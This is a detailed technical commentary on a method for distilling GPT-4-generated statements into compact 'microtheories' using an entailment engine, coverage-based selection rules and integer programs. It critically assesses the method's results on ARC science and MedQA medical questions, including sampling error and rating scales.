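The two removal passes left 8,722 science statements, far too many for anyone to read through, and many of them serve the same purpose. Weir and colleagues give the example of a statement that an object's mass determines the force it takes to cause a given acceleration, and another that "the force acting on an object equals mass times acceleration". A physicist would say that the equation implies the vaguer statement, so a perfect entailment classifier might have deleted the vaguer one. Even a perfect classifier could not help with other pairs, because neither statement entails the other. For example, the pool includes a statement that the Earth turns on its axis from west to east once every 24 hours, and another that the Earth's rotation regulates the cycle of day and night, not the seasons. Either could support an answer about why night follows day.

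This is functional redundancy, in which two statements that are not paraphrases play the same role in answering the same questions. Whether two statements are redundant depends on the questions as well as the statements. The equation and the vaguer statement are interchangeable if the exam only tests which of two objects needs more force, but the equation is necessary if the exam also tests how many newtons are needed.

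The last stage of the method is to examine which statements support which answers. The researchers set a limit of *n* statements, with values from 10 to 1,000, and try to choose the most useful ones. A second version of Newton's law would be harmless if there were no limit, but with one it may take the place of a statement needed to answer another question.

### How the engine finds alternative bases

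Weir and colleagues introduced the entailment engine, TREEWISE, in their earlier paper on informal logic. It works mainly backwards from a hypothesis, for example that a truck needs more force to stop than a car travelling at the same speed. The engine retrieves related statements from the pool, and a language model proposes sets of two or three premises that might together entail the hypothesis. One set might be that objects with a larger mass need more force to stop and that a truck has a larger mass than a car. A classifier judges whether the premises entail the hypothesis, and the engine discards the set if they don't. Otherwise, it looks for support for each premise in the pool and in the text of the question. If it finds none for a premise, it breaks that premise down in the same way.

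A tree is complete when all its leaves have support. The engine keeps searching after it finds a complete tree, because another set of premises may lead to different leaves. Those leaves give a second way to support the same answer, and they are the evidence that two statements can replace each other.

If the classifier accepts a bad step, a statement gets credit for an answer it doesn't support, and if it rejects a good step, a useful statement may look useless. A search calls the classifier hundreds of times per question, and GPT-4 was too slow for that, so Weir and colleagues trained other models to imitate GPT-4's classifications of 24,000 steps in each of two domains. They then tested the models on science steps that people had labelled. A small model called RoBERTa scored 66 out of 100, GPT-4 scored 59, and the fine-tuned ChatGPT used in the microtheory experiments scored 48.

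For science questions, the researchers limited the search to two levels of breaking sentences down. For medical questions, which usually need longer arguments, they allowed up to 40 attempts to break a sentence down.

They also let the engine reuse its earlier conclusions. Once it has grounded an intermediate conclusion for one question, it adds that conclusion to the pool for all later questions. Suppose it has shown that heavier objects need more force to stop. For a later question about a train, it can start from that sentence instead of deriving it again. The borrowed sentence doesn't count as a statement in its own right, however. The program replaces it with the original statements that supported it, in every combination the engine found. If a basis contains statement *f*₁ and a borrowed conclusion *s*, and the engine had grounded *s* in either {*f*₂, *f*₃} or {*f*₂, *f*₄}, the result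 is two bases:

{*f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃} and {*f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₄}

These combinations multiply quickly. Three borrowed conclusions with ten bases each would give a thousand, which is the maximum the researchers allow per question.

Reusing conclusions makes it easier to see when two questions depend on the same principle, since a search that starts afresh each time can easily miss a combination it found before. It also lets the engine get past its depth limit, because a conclusion that took two steps for one question can serve as a leaf for the next. But the results then depend on the order of the questions, because each question can draw only on conclusions from earlier ones, starting with none for the first. Moving a conclusion to a new question is also somewhat risky, because the classifier judged the original step in the context of the old question. For example, the published diagram of medical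 proofs contains "These are indicative of diabetes", which means little without a particular patient's test results.

The engine found at least one basis for 744 of the 854 science training questions (87%) and 562 of the 641 medical ones (88%). The other 189 questions do not affect which statements are kept. GPT-4 had listed facts for those questions too, but the lists may have been wrong or incomplete, the removal passes may have deleted something needed, or the engine may have missed a valid tree.

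### Three rules

Weir and colleagues compare three rules for choosing a set *S* of statements from the condensed pool. The simplest keeps the statements that the engine used most. Let *u*(*f*) be the number of training questions for which statement *f* is a leaf of at least one tree. The usage rule maximizes

usage(*S*) = sum of *u*(*f*) over all *f* in *S*,

which just means sorting the statements by *u* and taking the top *n*.

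The full-coverage rule counts the questions for which *S* contains everything in at least one basis:

full(*S*) = number of questions that have some basis *B* with *B* ⊆ *S*.

The partial-coverage rule also gives credit for incomplete bases. For each question, it takes the basis that *S* covers best and adds up the shares:

partial(*S*) = sum over questions of the largest value of |*S* ∩ *B*| / |*B*| among the question's bases *B*.

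If *S* has two of the three statements in a question's best-covered basis, that question contributes two-thirds.

Counting uses can fill the budget with redundant statements. Suppose there are four questions and a budget of two statements. The engine can prove the first three answers from either statement A or its double A\* alone, and the fourth only from statement C. A and A\* each have a count of three and C has a count of one, so the usage rule keeps A and A\*. Together they cover only the first three questions, which A would cover by itself. The full-coverage rule keeps C and either A or A\*, which covers all four. The partial-coverage rule does the same, because each basis here has only one statement and so can't be partly complete.

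The two coverage rules disagree when bases are larger. Suppose each of four questions has a single basis:

- {*a*, *c*}: a pencil falls because gravity pulls objects down (*a*) and a pencil is denser than air (*c*).
- {*a*, *d*}: a spoon falls because of gravity (*a*) and because a spoon is denser than air (*d*).
- {*b*, *e*}: a nail conducts electricity because metals conduct (*b*) and a nail is metal (*e*).
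- {*b*, *f*}: a key conducts because metals conduct (*b*) and a key is metal (*f*).

The budget is again two.

| Statements kept | Questions fully covered | Total partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* | 1 | 1 + ½ + 0 + 0 = 1.5 |
| *a* and *b* | 0 | ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2 |

Full coverage favors a pair like *a* and *c*, gravity plus a fact about pencils, while partial coverage favors *a* and *b*, the two principles. The two principles don't complete any proof on their own. But if Wikipedia supplies the incidental facts, as Weir and colleagues intend, they lead to all four answers, while gravity and the fact about pencils lead to only two. Weir and colleagues similarly suggest that covering 70% of a basis for each of three questions may be better than covering two completely and the third not at all.

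The partial-coverage rule doesn't distinguish principles from other statements, though. For the pencil question, the fact about pencils gets the same half point as gravity, and gravity scores higher overall only because the spoon question needs it too. The rule also gives more credit to statements in short bases. A statement gets credit for a whole question if it supports the answer alone, half a question if it is one of two leaves, and a fifth if it is one of five. This favors sentences that nearly restate an answer over principles that must be combined with several other statements to support one.

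The partial-coverage rule can identify doubles only if the engine has found alternative bases. If every question has exactly one basis, the total is a weighted usage count, in which each statement adds 1/|*B*| for every basis *B* that contains it. A statement's score then doesn't depend on the others in the set, so the best set is the *n* statements with the highest scores. Suppose the engine proves one answer from A and another from A\*, without finding that A would have worked for both. The program will treat A and A\* as separate needs and may well keep both.

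### Finding the best set

Sorting is enough for the usage rule. The coverage rules are harder because the value of a statement depends on which others are in the set. There are more than 10²³⁵ ways to choose 100 statements from the science pool, so a computer cannot try them all.

If every basis has just one statement, maximizing full coverage is the same as the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to pick *n* sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Here each set contains the questions that one statement can answer. The problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best choice. But a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the statement that covers the most new questions, always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

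That guarantee does not hold when bases have several statements. In the example with the pencil and the key, no single statement completes a question, so a greedy method that counts complete questions scores all six statements equally when choosing the first.

Weir and colleagues instead write the choice as what they call a linear program. It is more precisely an integer program, since most of its variables must be 0 or 1. For full coverage, the variables are:

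- *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the set includes statement *i*;
- *y*ₖⱼ, which is 1 if the set includes all of basis *k* for question *j*;
- *z*ⱼ, which is 1 if question *j* has at least one complete basis.

The solver minimizes

sum of *x*ᵢ − *ω* × (sum of *z*ⱼ) − sum of *y*ₖⱼ,

where *ω* is a number large enough to outweigh everything else. Covering one more question is therefore always worth more than saving statements. Three constraints tie the variables together:

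- sum of *x*ᵢ ≤ *n*, which enforces the budget;
- sum of *x*ᵢ over the statements in basis *k* ≥ |*B*ₖⱼ| × *y*ₖⱼ, so a basis of three counts as complete only if the set includes all three;
- sum of *y*ₖⱼ over the bases of question *j* ≥ *z*ⱼ, so a question counts only if one of its bases is complete.

The stated priorities are to cover the most questions, then the most bases, and then to use the fewest statements. The formula doesn't quite follow this order, because it gives a complete basis and a statement the same weight. If completing one more basis of a question that already counts as covered takes two more statements, the solver leaves them out, although it should add them under the stated priorities.

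For partial coverage, *y*ₖⱼ becomes the fraction of basis *k* that the set contains, and a new variable *p*ⱼ is the coverage of question *j*. The solver minimizes the number of statements minus *ω* times the sum of the *p*ⱼ, so it pushes every *p*ⱼ as high as the constraints allow. Each basis also has a switch *z*ₖⱼ, which is 0 or 1, and exactly one switch per question is on. It is supposed to mark the best-covered basis. The usual way to write the upper limit is

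*p*ⱼ ≤ *y*ₖⱼ + *M*(1 − *z*ₖⱼ),

with *M* a large constant. For the marked basis, the second term vanishes and *p*ⱼ can't exceed that basis's coverage. For all the others, *M* makes the limit too loose to matter.

The preprint has *Mz*ₖⱼ in place of *M*(1 − *z*ₖⱼ), which wrongly loosens the limit for the marked basis and enforces it for the others. If a question has only one basis, that basis must be marked, so *p*ⱼ can exceed its real coverage, *y*ₖⱼ, by up to *M*. With two bases, the result happens to be correct because the solver can mark the worse one, so the better one limits *p*ⱼ. With three or more, *p*ⱼ can't exceed the second-lowest coverage. For example, if the set covers three bases by 100%, 50% and 0%, the printed version gives the question 50% instead of 100%.

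This is probably a misprint rather than a mistake in the code. In the researchers' charts, the partial-coverage rule consistently covers the training questions better than the other two rules, which would be surprising if the solver had optimized for the second-worst basis of each question.

### How much the training questions need

The engine never used about 5,000 of the 8,722 condensed science statements in any proof. Some of these are probably facts that GPT-4 listed about wrong answer options, and others may be true and important but irrelevant to this exam. A few dozen science statements each helped with more than ten questions, and the most used one helped with 23. Fewer medical statements helped with more than ten questions, but four of them, all about smoking, each helped with more than 30.

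Weir and colleagues then removed the budget and used another program to find the smallest set that contains a complete basis for every question the engine could prove.

| | Science, GPT-4 | Medicine, GPT-4 | Medicine, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a proof | 744 | 562 | 476 |
| Smallest full cover | 800 | 890 | 918 |
| Statements per question | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.9 |

GPT-4's medical ratio is about one and a half times its science ratio, though they describe it as nearly twice as high. They conclude that medical questions require more knowledge in total, which fits the subject.

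All three ratios are above one, which is a discouraging sign for compression. Writing down each correct answer would cover the 744 science questions with only 744 sentences, so the full cover is not a shorter way to store the answers to this exam. Its statements should still be more useful for new questions than a list of old answers.

The ratio is a poor measure of how much the questions have in common, however. Ten questions about why ten different objects fall can be answered with one statement about gravity and one about each object, or 1.1 statements per question. With a thousand objects the ratio would be 1.001, and it would never drop below one, even though every answer relies on the same principle. The science figure could result from 56 shared principles plus one separate fact for each of the 744 questions. It could also result from no sharing at all, if 688 questions needed one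 statement each and the other 56 needed two. The usage counts rule out the case with no sharing, since some statements clearly help with many questions, but they don't show how close the science questions are to the case with 56 shared principles.

The researchers also measured how much of the training questions each rule covered at each budget. Coverage rose with the budget, and the partial-coverage rule did best, as it had to if the solver worked, because it maximizes the same quantity that the researchers measured. With a budget of 1,000, it covered essentially every question that had a basis, as expected, since 800 science statements or 890 medical ones are enough. The program also picks the smaller set when coverage is equal, so if run exactly as described, it would stop at 800 science statements and leave 200 places empty. It is fairer to compare the rules on questions that weren't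 used to choose the statements, and on those the differences are less clear.

### Several versions of one law

A diagram of part of the 200-statement science microtheory shows what partial coverage keeps. It connects statements to 18 training answers, which form four clusters, one about the gravitational force between objects and three about force, mass and acceleration. One answer is that the net force on a 1,500-kilogram car is 3,000 newtons if it gains 2 meters per second every second. Another is that two school buses attract each other more strongly than pairs of lighter objects at the same distance. The program kept five statements from this part of the network, most of them about Newton's second law, and left out those that help with only one or two questions, such as the fact that a school bus is heavier than a bowling ball.

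In principle, "force equals mass times acceleration" could support all the answers that depend on the second law. Weir and colleagues suggest that the depth limit is one reason it didn't. To get from the equation to the truck, the engine would have to derive three things:

1. A greater mass needs more force for the same acceleration.
2. An object with a greater mass therefore needs more force to stop.
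3. A truck therefore needs more force to stop than a car.

That is three levels, and the limit is two. If the pool already contains the sentence in the first line, the engine can start there and stay within the limit. When the answer is a number of newtons, the most direct route is through the equation. Each version of the law is the shortest route to some of the answers, so it makes sense for the program to keep both. Reusing earlier conclusions can help only if the engine has already derived the sentence from the equation for an earlier question.

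A deeper search would probably allow fewer versions, but it would take more calls to the models and give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Having several versions may help a program that has to answer questions quickly, but it is less convenient for a person who wants to know what GPT-4 will state about mechanics, because five versions of one statement may look like five separate pieces of knowledge.

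The most used science statements follow the same pattern. The 100-statement microtheory keeps three of the four about inherited traits and three of the four about the Earth's rotation. It drops the statement that inheriting means receiving genetic information and traits from parents, and the one that confuses rotation with movement around a central point. Partial coverage therefore removes some of the functional redundancy, but a lot remains even with only 100 statements.

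For medicine, the program dropped six of the ten most used statements, and not always the ones an editor would drop. It kept the sentences about "the man" and the smoker with 40 pack-years, but dropped the textbook sentence on the main risk factor for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which the engine had used for 24 questions. The program has only the lists of bases to go on, with no information about how well a sentence is written, and the sentence about the man fits more proofs in those lists.

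The selection method also has no information about truth, so a false statement that helps to prove correct answers gets as much credit as a true one. For example, stopping a faster object in the same distance takes more force, but the mechanics diagram includes the claim that speed doesn't affect the force needed to stop an object. The claim does no harm in a question about two vehicles at the same speed, which may be how it got into the network.

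Like the removal passes, all three rules can only keep or drop sentences. Researchers who compress logic programs can also write new rules. If ten rules contain the same three conditions, a program can put those conditions in one new rule and have the ten refer to it. *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring Using Constrained Optimisation* (Liu, 2025) also treats compression as an optimization problem, but its solver decides which conditions go into the new rules. On several domains, this was faster than the previous best method and compressed the programs more, sometimes by 60%. Doing the same with five English versions of Newton's second law would mean writing one sentence to replace them and checking that the engine can still reach every answer from it.

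## Results on school science questions

Weir and colleagues tested their science microtheories on the 249 ARC questions they had set aside. They always combined a microtheory with Wikipedia, as a source of incidental facts. They used a copy from January 2021, cut into passages of 100 words, and varied what they added to it:

- a microtheory of 25 to 1,000 statements, chosen by one of the three rules;
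- the same number of statements drawn at random from the fact pool;
- the whole fact pool, all 20,561 statements;
- WorldTree, in a version with 12,657 facts.

The random sets serve as a control. Every statement in the pool comes from GPT-4's attempts to answer similar questions, so even a few chosen at random might help. A selection rule is useful only if the sets it chooses help more than random ones.

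### Proving the right answers

One test measured how many correct answers the engine could ground in Wikipedia, the added statements and the question itself. It grounded 84% with Wikipedia alone and 92% with the whole pool of statements added, so the number it failed to ground fell from about 40 to about 20. Larger microtheories let the engine ground more answers, and microtheories chosen by the rules did better than random ones.

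With a microtheory of 1,000 statements, the engine grounded about as many answers as it did with WorldTree. The microtheory is only 8% of WorldTree's size and was built automatically. This is a good result for the automatic method, but the difference in size is less impressive than it looks because the microtheory only had to cover nine topics, while WorldTree's annotators had explained more than 5,000 questions from across school science. Many of their facts could not have helped with these 249 questions. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection rules to WorldTree and keep its best 1,000 facts. GPT-4's output also depended partly on WorldTree, since the worked examples in its prompt consist of WorldTree facts.

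When the engine had the whole pool, about three quarters of the leaves came from it, even though Wikipedia alone had been enough for 84% of the answers. The way the researchers set up the search and counted the leaves explains much of the pool's high share. The search results listed pool statements ahead of Wikipedia passages, and if the engine found several trees for an answer, the researchers counted the one with the largest share of leaves from the pool. Three quarters is therefore closer to the most the pool could supply than to the share the answers required. About 20 answers probably depended on the pool, and for most of the others it replaced support that Wikipedia could have provided.

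Weir and colleagues suggest that the useful statements are either missing from Wikipedia or hard to find there. For school science, the second seems more likely. Wikipedia explains why night follows day, for example, but in a passage with a lot of other material. The engine has to retrieve that passage and identify the relevant fact. A short sentence that GPT-4 wrote as a premise is much easier to use.

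However, replacing Wikipedia with the pool is worse for anyone who wants an independent check on GPT-4. People wrote the text in Wikipedia, while GPT-4 generated the statements in the pool, and nobody had checked whether they were true. A reader can inspect those statements one at a time, but the tree only connects some of GPT-4's statements to others.

### Choosing between the options

Answering the questions is a harder test than grounding the correct answers, because an engine that accepted every argument would ground all the correct answers and all the wrong ones too. To answer a question, the engine tries to prove each option and picks the one it can ground, or the one with the highest-scoring tree if it can ground several.

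With Wikipedia alone, the system answered 69.2% of the questions correctly. Adding 100 or 500 statements generally made no difference, and adding 100 random ones lowered the score, apparently because irrelevant statements interfered with the search. Accuracy rose to 73% with 1,000 statements, regardless of how they were chosen, and to 78% with the whole pool of statements, which was also better than with WorldTree. The abstract by Weir and colleagues gives the largest gain as 8 points, but the increase from 69.2% to 78% is closer to 9.

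With Wikipedia alone, the engine could prove the right answer to 84% of the questions but chose the right answer to only 69%. If the searches were the same in both tests, it had a proof of the right answer but chose a wrong one for at least 15% of the questions. With the whole pool, the figure is at least 14%. The pool seems to have helped the engine prove more right answers without making it much better at rejecting wrong ones.

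The classifier is one plausible cause. In their earlier paper on informal logic, Weir and colleagues compared the fine-tuned ChatGPT's judgments of science steps with those of human annotators. Of the steps the model accepted, annotators had marked only 46% as valid, and it rejected 42% of the steps they had marked valid. The paper's definition of a good argument may add to the problem. Under its guide, annotators ignore the word "best" in a question if the argument doesn't mention the other options. When a question asks which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide, an argument that erosion widened it can pass, but so can an argument that some other process contributed. The engine then has to choose between the two proofs by their scores.

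### Which differences exceed the sampling error

Even with nothing else changed, the engine would get a somewhat different score on another 249 questions from the same topics. If it answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 69.2% of 249 questions, this is 2.9 percentage points. The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives roughly 63% to 75%. For the difference between two scores, the standard error is

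√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*),

and a difference clears the sampling error if it is more than 1.96 times as large.

| Comparison | Difference | Needed to clear the error | Clears it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding: Wikipedia alone (84%) and with the whole pool (92%) | 8 points | 5.7 | Yes |
| Accuracy: Wikipedia alone (69.2%) and with the whole pool (78%) | 8.8 points | 7.7 | Yes |
| Accuracy: Wikipedia alone (69.2%) and with 1,000 statements (73%) | 3.8 points | 8.0 | No |
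| Accuracy: 1,000 statements (73%) and the whole pool (78%) | 5 points | 7.5 | No |

So the whole pool clearly helped, but the benefit of a 1,000-statement microtheory is uncertain.

This calculation is rather strict, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Both came from the same 249, and both versions of the system usually miss the same hard questions, so a better test would compare how many answers changed in each direction. The 1,000 statements gained about ten questions overall, but the published totals don't show how many answers changed. If the statements corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they corrected 25 and spoiled 15, the figure would be about 15%.

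All three rules gained about 4 points, but these gains are not independent evidence because the rules chose from the same condensed pool and were tested on the same questions. A lucky sample of questions would have helped all three. The similar scores also don't show that the rules are equally good, because the test had too few questions to detect a difference of a few points.

### What brevity costs

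The whole pool did better than every shorter set. Its lead over the 1,000-statement microtheories is only about 12 questions, which is within the error given in the table, but the grounding test shows the same pattern, so shortening the set probably lowers accuracy.

How useful a shortened set is depends on who will use it. For a program, 1,000 statements are a fairly good compromise, because they gave a little under half of the full pool's gain in accuracy with less than 5% of its statements. For a person, 1,000 statements are a lot to read, and they outnumber the training questions they came from. A person could read 100 statements in a few minutes, but a set that small didn't generally improve accuracy, even though GPT-4o judged that it held a statement central to the answer for 72% of the test questions. Wikipedia may already have supplied many of those principles, or the engine may have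 had the principle and still failed to build a proof from it.

The engine never used most of the pool's statements in any test proof, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will need. For example, the statement that whales use ocean currents and temperature gradients to guide their migration helped with only one training question, so it is not in the 100-statement microtheory. A new question about migration might well depend on it. Cutting repeats can also hurt, because different versions of the same law are shortcuts to different answers.

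It is also unclear which stage of the method loses the accuracy, because the comparison covers only the 1,000 selected statements and the original pool, not the condensed pool. If the condensed pool also scored 78%, the whole loss would come from the budget rather than from removing repeats. If it scored 73%, the loss would come from removing repeats, and choosing better statements from the condensed pool might not help much.

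### The distance from GPT-4's own score

GPT-4 does far better on these exams without a microtheory or an engine. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a score of 96.3% on ARC, with 25 example questions in the prompt. That is about 18 points above the engine's best result, or about 45 questions out of 249. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI used different questions, those in ARC's Challenge set. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this set as 2,590 questions chosen to defeat methods that only retrieve text. GPT-4 would probably do about as well on the 249 questions, since they are unlikely to be harder than the Challenge set.

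The 78% score depends on both the statements and the engine, so it doesn't show that the pool holds only four fifths of what GPT-4 knows about school science. The engine may have missed some questions because the pool and Wikipedia lacked a necessary fact, and others because it had every fact but couldn't combine them, or chose a wrong answer based on a bad proof. The experiment has no condition that separates these failures.

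An earlier test suggests that much of the gap comes from the engine. Weir and colleagues ran it on 340 EntailmentBank questions with WorldTree as its only source, and it scored 79.2%. Annotators had already written a tree for each question, largely from WorldTree facts, so the corpus contained most of the necessary knowledge. The search method also mattered. When the researchers instead had ChatGPT write a whole tree at once from the same corpus, and kept the best of five attempts for each option, accuracy was only 68.7%. The earlier test used different questions, so its scores can't be directly compared with the later ones, but it shows that an engine can fall well short of 96% even with a carefully written corpus.

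In that test the engine ran on ChatGPT and smaller models. Its classifiers were trained partly on GPT-4's judgments, but it did not use GPT-4 to answer the questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 85.2% on the Challenge set when it answered directly. Making a model prove its answers from stated facts can evidently reduce accuracy, because the model can no longer rely on knowledge it hasn't stated.

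The engine may also be handicapped by having to build a separate proof for each option. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared two ways of giving ARC questions to models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 93% on the Challenge set when it saw all the options together, but only 64% when it considered each one without seeing the others. The right answer to some questions depends on what the other options are. If a question asks which animal has the greatest mass, "puppy" is right when the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong when they are a horse and an elephant. Using GPT-4o to sort the questions, Borchmann estimated that 31% of the Challenge set and 21% of the Easy set are of this kind. The engine's handicap is probably milder, because the question text it works from can include the other options. One of its proofs about gravity, for example, includes the statement that a school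 bus is heavier than a skateboard, a bowling ball and a refrigerator. But the engine still has to find and prove such comparisons, while a model that answers directly can compare the options without proving anything.

To estimate how much of the gap comes from the statements and how much from the engine's models, the researchers could keep the statements fixed and use much stronger models. A rise in accuracy to 95% would suggest that the statements were nearly sufficient, but a strong model might also accept an argument with a missing premise because it had learned the premise in training, which would make the set look more complete than it is. The researchers would have to check that every proof depended on the listed statements, for example by deleting some of them and seeing whether the proofs failed.

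Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or repeated the ARC tests with a model from 2025 or 2026. The repetition with Mixtral covered only the medical questions. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score about 98% on ARC under most of the scoring schemes compared. A model at that level would miss about five of the 249 questions, so a microtheory could improve its accuracy very little. A new experiment could still measure how much of that 98% an engine can reproduce from a list of statements short enough to read.

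## Results on medical exam questions, and how many questions a topic needs

Weir and colleagues ran the grounding test on 186 medical exam questions from MedQA, giving the engine medical textbooks as well as Wikipedia. The textbooks came from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA. The paper's collection for the American exam has 18 books that medical students commonly use.

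The engine grounded 80% of the correct answers both with these texts alone and with GPT-4's whole pool added. The chart from Weir and colleagues shows no rise in grounding rates for medicine, although they write that rates rose substantially in both domains. Larger microtheories supplied more of the leaves, but the number of answers the engine could ground showed no clear trend. With the whole pool, about 45% of the leaves came from GPT-4's statements, compared with three quarters in science. In medicine, those statements mostly replaced textbook passages in proofs that the engine could have built without them.

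Weir and colleagues suggest that medicine has fewer general principles and more isolated facts. The textbooks are another likely reason. Two doctors working with Jin and colleagues searched the 18 books for the answers to 100 sampled questions and found enough evidence for 88, so GPT-4's statements could add less to those books than to Wikipedia in the science test. The answers that stayed ungrounded may also have needed longer arguments than the search could build, in which case more statements would not help.

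The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 186 questions and a rate of 80%, a difference has to reach about 8 points to exceed the sampling error. The researchers used only science questions to test whether microtheories help the engine choose between answer options. There, the engine often chose a wrong answer even when it had a proof of the right one, so the medical grounding rate is a poor guide to how many questions the engine would get right.

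### Ratings by two medical students

Grounding tests depend on the engine, so Weir and colleagues also asked people to judge the statements. They recruited two senior medical students and developed a five-point scale with them for how essential a statement is to the American licensing exam. They sampled up to 25 statements from each of 21 sets. The sets came in seven sizes, from 10 to 1,000 statements, with one set of each size chosen by usage, one by partial coverage and one at random. Many statements appeared in several samples, so there were 314 different ones to rate.

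The students rated each statement separately and then settled their disagreements. Before that, they had given the same score 86% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, compared with 0.53 for annotators on entailment steps under the stricter guide.

The partial-coverage sets averaged at least 4 at every size. This was 0.6 to 1.2 points above the random sets, which often averaged below 3.5. The usage sets scored at least half a point above the random ones. Partial coverage scored higher than usage at the smaller sizes but not at 1,000 statements, perhaps because both sets then include many statements that help with only one or two questions.

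If the scores within a set have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two samples of 25 has to be about 0.55 points to exceed the sampling error. The lead over random selection is large enough, and it appeared at every size, so the selection stage very probably picks statements that are more useful for the exam.

Usefulness for the exam is different from generality, though. A statement scores 5 if it is either fundamental to a whole area of medicine or specific enough to settle a question. One example of a 5 is that a deletion at a particular place on chromosome 11 can cause Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, a rare growth disorder. An example of a 4 is that both parents must carry a mutated gene for a child to inherit a recessive disease, although this is much closer to what most people would call a principle.

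The scale also combines usefulness with truth. A statement with a false element scores 2, but so does a true and obvious one, such as that the spine is part of the musculoskeletal system. A completely false statement scores 1, but so does a useless one about some patient's test results. Readers therefore can't work out the error rate from the average scores. If a third of the statements in a set contained an error and scored 2, the set would still average 4 if all the others scored 5. The real share of errors is probably lower, since some true statements must have scored below 5, but the study doesn't measure it. That is a serious gap for a list of medical claims that people are supposed to check and trust. The students already had to consider whether each statement was true in order to score it, so marking it true or false separately would have taken little extra time.

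### The same experiments with Mixtral

To find out whether the method depends on GPT-4, Weir and colleagues repeated the medical experiments with Mixtral-8x22B. Mixtral listed about 17 general statements per question, compared with GPT-4's 26. Using Mixtral's condensed pool, the engine could prove the right answer to 74% of the training questions, compared with 88% using GPT-4's. Mixtral's statements were also less reusable. None helped with more than 22 training questions, while GPT-4's most used statement helped with 45. This slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because that statement is one of the patient-specific sentences that the filter missed.

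On the test questions, the order was reversed. Adding Mixtral's whole pool raised the grounding rate from 81% to 85%, while with GPT-4's pool it was 80%. Neither the 4-point rise nor the 5-point lead over GPT-4 exceeds the sampling error, so these results are not evidence that Mixtral's statements are better. They do suggest that the grounding rate is a weak measure of the pool's quality once the engine has the textbooks.

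### How often a set holds a central statement

Weir and colleagues also measured the statements' relevance without using the engine's proofs. For each test question, they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, score how relevant each statement in a set is to the correct answer. A score of 5 means the statement is core knowledge without which nobody could answer the question. The set counts as relevant to the question if at least one statement scores 5.

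Weir's group adapted the scale from Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, where science teachers rated facts as core, important, extra detail or irrelevant. They added a level so that a statement explaining only why a wrong option is wrong scores 4.

A set of 100 statements chosen by partial coverage from GPT-4's pools held a central statement for 72.3% of the science questions but only 30.1% of the medical ones. With 1,000 statements, the set held one for about 90% of the science questions and a little under 70% of the medical ones. The whole pools reached nearly 100% and 93%, respectively.

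A more detailed chart compares the selection rules. The pool sizes in its medical half match Mixtral's, so the medical results presumably come from Mixtral's statements.

| Statements | Science, random | Science, partial coverage | Medicine (Mixtral), random | Medicine (Mixtral), partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.3% | 56.6% | 3.2% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 33.7% | 72.3% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
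| 200 | 47.0% | 75.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% |
| 500 | 73.1% | 86.3% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 90.4% | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| Whole pool | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

The science columns are the best evidence that partial coverage works as intended. At 100 statements, partial coverage scored more than 20 points (about 59 questions) higher than both the usage rule (48.6%) and full coverage (43.0%). The test of answering questions found no such difference between the rules. By 1,000 statements the advantage was nearly gone, and a random selection did almost as well. Careful selection therefore matters most for sets short enough for a person to read. In medicine, partial coverage did no better than the other two rules at 100 statements.

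These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and relevance is hard to judge even for people. The teachers who rated facts for Jansen and colleagues had 8 to 20 years of experience, but they gave the same rating only 61% of the time. They said it was difficult to rate a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation, which GPT-4o was not shown.

Because a single high score is enough for a set to count as relevant, mistakenly high scores would also raise the figures for large sets more than those for small ones. Suppose GPT-4o had an independent 1 in 500 chance of wrongly giving each irrelevant statement a 5. A set of 100 irrelevant statements would then have an 18% chance of counting as relevant. For large sets, the researchers scored only the 270 statements that a search ranked highest for the question, and 270 irrelevant statements would have a 42% chance.

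One pair of results shows that the measure is somewhat unreliable. Mixtral's condensed pool scored 86.6% and its full pool 84.9%, although the full pool contains every statement in the condensed one. Either GPT-4o scored some statements inconsistently, or repeats in the full pool pushed a central statement out of the top 270. The difference is only 1.7 points, or about three questions, which is small compared with the 42-point gap between science and medicine at 100 statements.

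### Estimating how many questions a topic needs

Someone building a microtheory for a new topic must decide how many questions to collect. No number makes the microtheory complete, so Weir and colleagues define a weaker standard, p-relevance. A microtheory is p-relevant to a topic if it has probability *p* of containing at least one statement that scores 5 for a question drawn at random from that topic. They write *p* as a percentage, so a 90-relevant microtheory contains a central statement for nine out of ten questions on average.

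To estimate *p*, they built pools from different numbers of training questions, measured the relevance of each pool on test questions, and fitted a curve:

*y* = *s* · *V* · *x*ʰ / (*K*ʰ + *x*ʰ)

Here *x* is the number of training questions and *y* is the expected relevance. The product *s* · *V* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *K* is the number of questions at which the curve reaches half that ceiling, and *h* controls how quickly it rises. This is a version of the Hill equation, which biochemists use to describe how binding increases with concentration. The extra factor *s* doesn't change the curve's shape, since only its product with *V* matters.

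The fitted curves give these estimates:

- School science needs about 940 training questions for 90-relevance.
- Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, needs about 1,657.
- MedQA needs about 8,953.

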